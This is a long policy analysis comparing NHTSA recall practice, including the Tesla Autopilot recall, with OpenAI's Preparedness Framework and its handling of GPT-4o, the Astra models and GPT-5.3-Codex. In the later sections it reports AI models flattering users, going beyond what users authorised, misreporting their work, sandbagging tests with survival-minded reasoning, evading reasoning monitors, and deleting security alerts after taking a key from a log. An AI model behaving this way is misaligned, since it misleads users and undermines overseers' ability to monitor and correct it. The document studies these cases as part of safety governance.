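As at the NRC, low risk doesn't automatically excuse a breach, but a vehicle manufacturer can petition NHTSA for an exemption from the recall on the grounds that the problem is inconsequential to safety. Under Part 556 of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone interested can submit data and arguments before the agency decides. The exemption formally covers defects as well as broken standards. But a defect triggers a recall only if it involves an unreasonable risk, so it's hard to see how such a defect could be inconsequential.

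NHTSA compares the faulty product with one that meets the standard. In 2013 it granted a petition from Osram Sylvania, which makes vehicle bulbs, because the noncompliant bulb would expose people to no significantly greater risk than a similar compliant one. The same year it granted a petition from General Motors because the fault didn't affect whether an air bag would deploy correctly.

In a Federal Register (2024) notice, NHTSA denied a petition from Daimler Trucks North America about some of its Thomas Built school buses from model years 2019 to 2022. The buses didn't fully meet the part of the emergency exit standard that covers labels, including the size and position of the lettering. In these decisions, NHTSA considers the danger to someone in the kind of event the rule is meant for, in this case a passenger trying to get out of a bus in an emergency. The company therefore can't get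 its petition granted by showing that few buses ever need evacuating.

This test is stricter than multiplying probability by consequence, because it leaves out how often the emergency happens. That seems reasonable for a safety standard, since the people who write a rule about emergency exits already know that emergencies are rare.

NHTSA also generally gives no weight to an absence of complaints or injuries, because people may have had a problem without reporting it, or may have one later. To use invented numbers, suppose a manufacturer has sold 1,000 buses with a bad label, and each bus has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an evacuation in which the label matters. The expected number of such evacuations over three years is 1,000 × 3 × 0.0001, or 0.3. Even if the bad label trapped someone in every one of them, there is about a 74% chance that nobody would be trapped in those three years,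 because no such evacuation would happen.

The exemption relieves a manufacturer only of the duties to notify owners and fix vehicles, as NHTSA explained in a 1995 letter to a lawyer for a vehicle importer. The importer's alleged failures concerned its duties as a registered importer, so there was no legal basis for the petition.

A similar procedure could work for the imaginary AI company with the late test. The company would publish what it had missed and why it thought the delay was harmless, outsiders could object, and a third party would decide.

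### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, covering all its models with Autopilot. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which steers the car, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver has to supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the car. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) named no federal standard that the cars had broken. The stated problem was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". A driver who stopped paying attention, or didn't notice that Autosteer had switched off, might be more likely to crash.

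NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. They excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

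For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds, which is usually plenty of time to brake. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. A trigger tied to those checks would have missed these crashes because the checks were too weak. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak driver checks with a system that drivers could use very freely.

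Tesla never accepted this analysis. It wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring". Tesla said at the time of the recall that its customers were far safer with Autopilot available, according to EV inFocus. Its figures for the last quarter of 2022 were one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million miles without it.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Tesla designed Autosteer mainly for highways, where cars crash less often per mile. Tesla's published crash rates also typically count crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an air bag deployment. But NHTSA didn't have a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's data had gaps. The agency relied mainly on how the crashes had happened, including whether an attentive driver could have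 avoided them.

Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about a flaw with an average. Even a correct average wouldn't have settled the dispute, because a system can prevent more crashes than it causes and still have a flaw that kills people and that its maker could fix.

### Whether the remedy worked

Tesla began sending out the remedy on the day it filed the recall. The new software made some alerts larger, checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations, and suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored its alerts. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 vehicles, about 90%, had the remedy by Tesla's first report in May 2024. By January 2026 this had risen to 2,007,492, about 99%.

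These numbers show how many cars received the software, but not how much safer it made them. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after learning of crashes in cars that already had the fix. Its letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), listed 20:

- In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path.
- In six, the car lost grip on a slippery road.
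- In five, the driver seemed to have switched off the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

Twenty crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far people had driven with Autopilot on. The agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would help to show whether crashes had become rarer. It also compared the old and new software directly. With the camera that watches the driver covered, engineers found no difference in when the warnings began. This is a bad sign for a fix that was supposed to hold drivers' attention, though it doesn't show that the whole remedy failed.

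Part of the remedy was also optional. Tesla had added a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow noticeably. But on cars already on the road, the owner had to turn the setting on in a menu, and could turn it off again, even while driving. A car could therefore count as remedied even if its driver never used the setting.

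NHTSA also asked about updates that Tesla had sent outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. If the updates fixed a safety defect, they arguably belonged in the recall, which would have required Tesla to tell owners about the problem and report how many cars it had fixed. Remote updates make repairs much faster, but they also let a company fix a dangerous fault without acknowledging it as a safety defect.

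Perhaps no warning system could have fixed the problem. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, told the Associated Press (in Fortune, 2024) that people have little left to do mentally once a system takes over the steering. They can face the road and still be thinking about something else. If Cummings is right, better alerts may help somewhat but won't make people good at supervising Autopilot.

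CBT News still described Autopilot as under investigation in October 2025, and NHTSA had published no conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. In November 2026 the agency opened a similar inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into Waymo's fix for robotaxis that had committed school-bus violations, according to CBT News.

### Reporting crashes without proof of fault

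Of the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed, 510 were reported under its Standing General Order, which requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The latest version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, covers both robotaxis and systems like Autopilot that a driver must supervise. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash had one of several results. According to *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, these include a death, a trip to hospital and an air bag deployment. This is an outcome trigger, because nobody has to show that the system caused the crash or that anyone broke a rule.

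The order inevitably covers crashes that provide little evidence about the software. Investigators attributed 82 of the 510 crashes to another vehicle, and found that in 50 more Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. They could discard these quickly. If the order had covered only crashes that were Autopilot's fault, Tesla would have decided which crashes qualified before the agency saw any of them.

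NHTSA issued the third amendment on April 24, 2025, and it took effect on June 16, according to the Department of Transportation. It removed the requirement to report a crash of a car with a driver-assistance system if the only reason for reporting was that the car had to be towed away. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests consumer products, criticised the agency for scaling back requirements instead of strengthening them.

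The change saves companies work, but the lost reports could matter because crashes that hurt nobody can reveal a fault that would kill someone at a higher speed. None of the 145 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot lost traction was fatal, yet Tesla later sent out an update to reduce such crashes. The NRC made a similar tradeoff in 2026 when it gave less weight to faults with no actual impact. NHTSA considered further changes to the order in 2026 and took public comments until June 25.

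A duty to report only helps if the reports arrive. CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems* describes a separate investigation into whether Tesla repeatedly filed late. The agency can pursue this whatever the risk in each crash, much as the NRC punishes interference with its oversight separately from its risk grades. Outsiders see even less than NHTSA does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes from federal filings, but redactions limited what the public could learn about them. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more advanced system, which drivers must also supervise.)

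### What carries over to AI models

An AI model that customers use through its developer's servers resembles Autopilot in two ways. First, many people use the same version, so a flaw in it is present for all of them. Tesla similarly estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. Second, the developer can fix the model remotely, and faster than Tesla can fix its cars, because customers don't have to install anything. However, the developer can't fix copies that people run themselves after downloading the model's weights.

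Serious problems may also appear only in use, and a defect ground would help most with those. The imaginary company's coding agent, which uses other people's passwords, breaks no rule. Under a law like the vehicle statute, the company would still have to tell customers and fix the agent if the risk was unreasonable. A usage policy that made customers responsible for supervising the agent wouldn't remove that duty. Tesla told drivers that they were responsible at all times, but NHTSA still treated foreseeable misuse as part of the defect.

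A defect would be much harder to define in a general-purpose AI model. A car has a bounded function, carrying people along roads without hitting anything. NHTSA could sort most of the relevant Autopilot crashes into three types and compare the frontal ones with what an attentive driver would have done. The same AI model may write software, answer medical questions and plan laboratory work, and no single comparison covers all of these. Some abilities are also dangerous only when certain people use them. A model that finds security holes for a company's own testers is working as intended, but an intruder could use the same ability to break in.

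AI harms are also harder to count. A car crash leaves a wreck and often a police report, but Tesla didn't know about every crash involving Autopilot. Someone who plans an attack with a model's help may never tell anyone, and the victim of a stolen password may not discover the theft for months. A regulator would want to act on the worst harms, such as a biological attack, before one happened. As with the school-bus labels, the absence of injuries would be poor evidence of safety.

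The Autopilot investigation took 28 months to lead to a recall, even though investigators had crashes to count. AI developers often replace a model sooner than that, so an equally slow inquiry could easily finish after everyone had stopped using the model. Its successor might well have the same flaw.

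## What OpenAI's capability thresholds caught and missed in three models

AI developers can act much faster than NHTSA did with Autopilot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, within days of its release because the updated model flattered people too much. In August 2026 the company paused some work on GPT-6 Astra, a new model that might be able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. In September it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less honest about its own work. Only the August decision came from a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

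### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on April 15, 2025. Version 2 covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The state laws set much lower thresholds of more than fifty people or a billion dollars, so an attack that killed two hundred people could legally be a catastrophe without meeting OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document about legal compliance, acknowledges that the definitions may differ.

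OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the bar above.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
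- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people suffer the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to head it off.

Measurability is unrelated to how dangerous a capability is, but OpenAI presumably makes it a criterion because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Some dangers that fail the criteria become "research categories", which OpenAI mainly promises to study. One of these is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could.

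Three categories met all five criteria, and each has two levels.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
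| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model can fully automate AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

For a model at the High level, OpenAI must have strong security during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. (Critics have since disputed what one clause requires on safeguards against misbehaving models inside the company.) For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

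To find a model's capability level, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests. It decides in advance which scores count as warning signs, and can follow up with slower studies by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the results along with any other evidence, such as reasons to doubt the tests. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards and the risk that remains with them in place.

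The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the committee supposedly has the power to halt a release.

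In the NRC's terms, these decisions are risk-informed, since people use judgement as well as test scores. But the framework has no equivalent of the NRC's colour limits. OpenAI has said how bad a harm must be to count as severe, but not what chance of it the company would accept, so an outsider can't check whether safeguards have minimised a risk "sufficiently". The company can also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

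Version 2 was still in force in early December 2026. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, but it had not yet published a replacement. In November, it graded its GPT-6.2 models using the same categories and levels.

### GPT-4o: the update that flattered people

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

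The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It praised people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for mental health.

The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. OpenAI had added a score to this stage of training that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

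Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the test results and user feedback, despite the expert testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was especially weak evidence because people tend to like a model that tries too hard to please them.

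The Preparedness Framework didn't apply because none of its three categories covers flattery. It requires an assessment only when a release could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and making a model more agreeable doesn't make it more useful for building weapons.

Nine days before the rollout began, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. But keeping the category would probably not have stopped the update. A capability test measures how well a model can change people's minds when someone wants it to, and GPT-4o's problem was that it kept agreeing with people unprompted.

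The update conflicted with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. An NRC inspector might well have called the launch a performance deficiency, because the company fell short of its own standard after its testers had hinted at the problem. But breaking that standard didn't block a launch at OpenAI. The safety tests that could block one mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for deception mainly to track progress.

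After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to start treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty, but said that its current models did not yet fully reflect them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

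### GPT-6 Astra: the threshold worked

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High.

OpenAI acted on the possibility without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place.

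By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During this test the model also found and used two flaws that weren't public. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

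OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement, but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and monitoring.

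OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security limits but harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI hadn't found such evasion to be common in ordinary use, but it makes the residual risk harder to estimate.

Still, the threshold worked as intended. Testers knew what ability to look for and found signs of it before release, and the finding led to stronger safeguards. Astra was at least as capable on September 3 as on August 7, but OpenAI argued that it could be released because the residual risk had fallen.

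It's difficult to say how much of the caution came from the threshold. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training, which followed that intrusion, and OpenAI kept a large training run on hold until August 28. The pause in non-compliant Astra work and the extra monitoring were more clearly due to the threshold, though OpenAI might have applied it less strictly if the intrusion hadn't just happened.

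OpenAI's actions also didn't quite match the 2025 framework. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but didn't. The framework called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI paused only some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. In its defence, in August it only suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed this, it had described what the safeguards must do. They had to stop malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with Astra, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by Astra itself. OpenAI published test results for these safeguards but didn't say what results would count as a pass.

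In November, the framework's lack of a level above Critical became a further limitation. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on a test with recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models are Critical, so the increase crossed no threshold. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions anyway, which somewhat hindered legitimate security researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a higher level might be needed. Without one, no threshold will require OpenAI to respond as cyber ability keeps growing.

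### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped by a judgement

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it said it would not, because the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The new model was less accurate about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. It would carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

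This resembles the imaginary coding agent's password habit. It may also be a side effect of making agents more useful, since users want an agent that gets past obstacles, and some obstacles are meant to keep the agent out. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This was a judgement about behaviour, and OpenAI cited no Preparedness threshold in its public explanation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, attributed the decision to the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users, as thezvi reported.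 Shelving the model fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o episode, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

The framework could also have supported the same decision on other grounds. GPT-6.1 Astra was almost certainly at the Critical level in cybersecurity, since the versions before and after it both were. A model at that level needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions. To show that these safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI can argue, among other things, that the model shows very few signs of deception. That argument is weaker for a more deceptive model, even if the model is no more capable. Behaviour can therefore affect the residual risk under the framework, but mainly for models that have already crossed a capability threshold, and a less capable model could mislead its users just as often without crossing one.

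Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what standard a model had to meet for release. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This seems very similar to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been milder. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good scores less reassuring.

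### How far the rewrite has gone

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. It wanted to go beyond its existing approach and cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. OpenAI has since published new rules piece by piece.

On September 29 OpenAI issued guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that checks for this approval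 and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but wanted them to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. The NRC's accident precursor programme is based on the similar idea that a failure can show one layer of protection is weak even if another layer stopped it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. Each review considers both the model and its safeguards. In research, the model trains in isolated environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. They may give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so at that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's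 own good behaviour and on monitoring.

These reviews depend on where a model will be deployed, so they happen whether or not it has crossed a capability threshold. They should therefore cover a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cites as a model it held back. It is less clear that they would cover a case like GPT-4o, where the company changed the personality of a model that was already public. OpenAI is also vague about who decides. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, whereas under version 2 the group reviews every release in scope.

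### Whether the framework should stay narrow

OpenAI set the bar so high to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. The Astra case supports this approach because the Critical level described a specific ability, so testers could look for it and managers knew what a positive result would require. If the Safety Advisory Group also had to rule on every change in a chatbot's tone, it would have less time for models that can attack critical systems. The NRC screens out minor deficiencies for much the same reason. An AI safety researcher anonymously told Fortune in 2025 that it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because testers struggle to evaluate it before release.

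The objection is that a small harm can add up when many people use the same model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a sycophantic model led to death or grave injury for one user in 100,000 per year (an invented rate), that would be 5,000 people a year. This would fall within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because the definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single event.

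The framework excludes such a harm because it requires harms to be instantaneous or irremediable. Sycophancy causes harm gradually, and the company can withdraw the model. OpenAI had the bad update in use for about five days. At the invented rate of 5,000 people a year, that would mean about 70 people (5,000 × 5/365). Fast withdrawal therefore prevents most of the harm if someone notices the problem.

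People noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was so obvious. A model that did a tenth as much harm per day might escape notice for two years, by which time it would have harmed 1,000 people. The milder fault would do far more damage in total because it would last longer. It would also be hard to detect, since nobody can easily count the people who made bad decisions because a chatbot encouraged them.

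This is a good reason to have firm rules for such harms, though they needn't be in the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy but no duty to delay a launch that broke it. By September 2026 it was willing to cancel a major release over the model's behaviour, which is an improvement. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, and could lower it without anyone outside the company knowing. It could start by publishing the scores for deception and unauthorised actions that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, next to those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released.

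## The complaint that GPT-5.3-Codex broke OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is public, unlike the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming tasks. The group said the release also broke California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which had taken effect in January.

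### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One of the ten topics the framework must address is the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company decides what to promise on each topic and can change its promises later, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

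The law also bans a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following its framework, about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework itself.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation". A breach is therefore enough to make a company liable, but a court could consider the risk when setting the penalty. The law includes no method for measuring severity.

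Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. An earlier version, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent compliance audits from 2030. Without audits, breaches are most likely to be discovered through companies' published documents or through employees, some of whom the law protects from retaliation for reporting violations.

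### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. The company said in the safety report published with it, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that this was its first launch of a model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

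The Midas Project based its argument on that rating. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the framework appears to require safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken its framework, which SB 53 legally required it to follow.

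OpenAI denied this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

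The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the model had become public by early December 2026, so no court has decided which reading is right.

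### What the framework's wording supports

OpenAI set out the framework's requirements in a table, with separate columns for the capability, the risk and the required safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI describes an autonomous model that could bypass the company's monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model).

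The critics' reading fits this wording better. OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", so it could have added one about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project.

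OpenAI's reading is still reasonable. The safeguards are supposed to address the risks listed beside them, and the only risk from a misaligned model in that row involves long-range autonomy. The ambiguity also predates the complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch from before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the safeguards, but that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. Its author called OpenAI very untrustworthy on AI safety, so was unlikely to be biased in the company's favor.

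On either reading, a model that really can't act autonomously needs no further safeguards, because the framework's appendix on misalignment lets OpenAI meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks this ability. The readings differ on the burden of proof. The critics' reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy before using it widely inside the company, while OpenAI's reading lets it go ahead unless it finds that the model has autonomy.

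OpenAI would have struggled to meet that burden. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The framework lets OpenAI rely on effective oversight instead, but the company monitored internal use asynchronously, so it could flag a harmful action without stopping it. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring wasn't adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

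So if the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI probably broke its framework. It could still argue that its internal use wasn't "large-scale", a term it never defined. That would be hard to argue, since OpenAI described its own monitoring of internal use as large-scale. A court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February.

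OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out. It also couldn't properly measure the model's autonomy, but there it assumed the opposite, that the model didn't have enough to matter. This second assumption meant that OpenAI didn't need safeguards it hadn't finished building.

The case that OpenAI made a misleading statement is weaker. In the system card's introduction, the company wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", which could suggest that all of them were in place. But it disclosed its narrower reading later in the same document, and the good-faith exemption might protect it anyway.

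### Whether the missing safeguards added risk

Even a clear breach might have added little risk. The added risk is roughly the product of three quantities:

added risk = chance that the model attempts serious harm inside the company × chance that the attempt succeeds without the missing safeguards × share of those successes that the safeguards would have prevented

The evidence on whether the model would attempt harm is fairly reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deception, similar to those of earlier models. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use also suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But Apollo found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

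There is more disagreement about whether an attempt would succeed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one simulation, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alert system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", which counts against its defence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

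Apollo gave the model 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and found that it outperformed human experts. But these were short tasks in which testers had told the model to commit sabotage, and the tasks didn't test whether it could avoid getting caught. In a harder test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, a security lab, the model completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* lists long-horizon planning among the model's weaknesses, which supports OpenAI's position.

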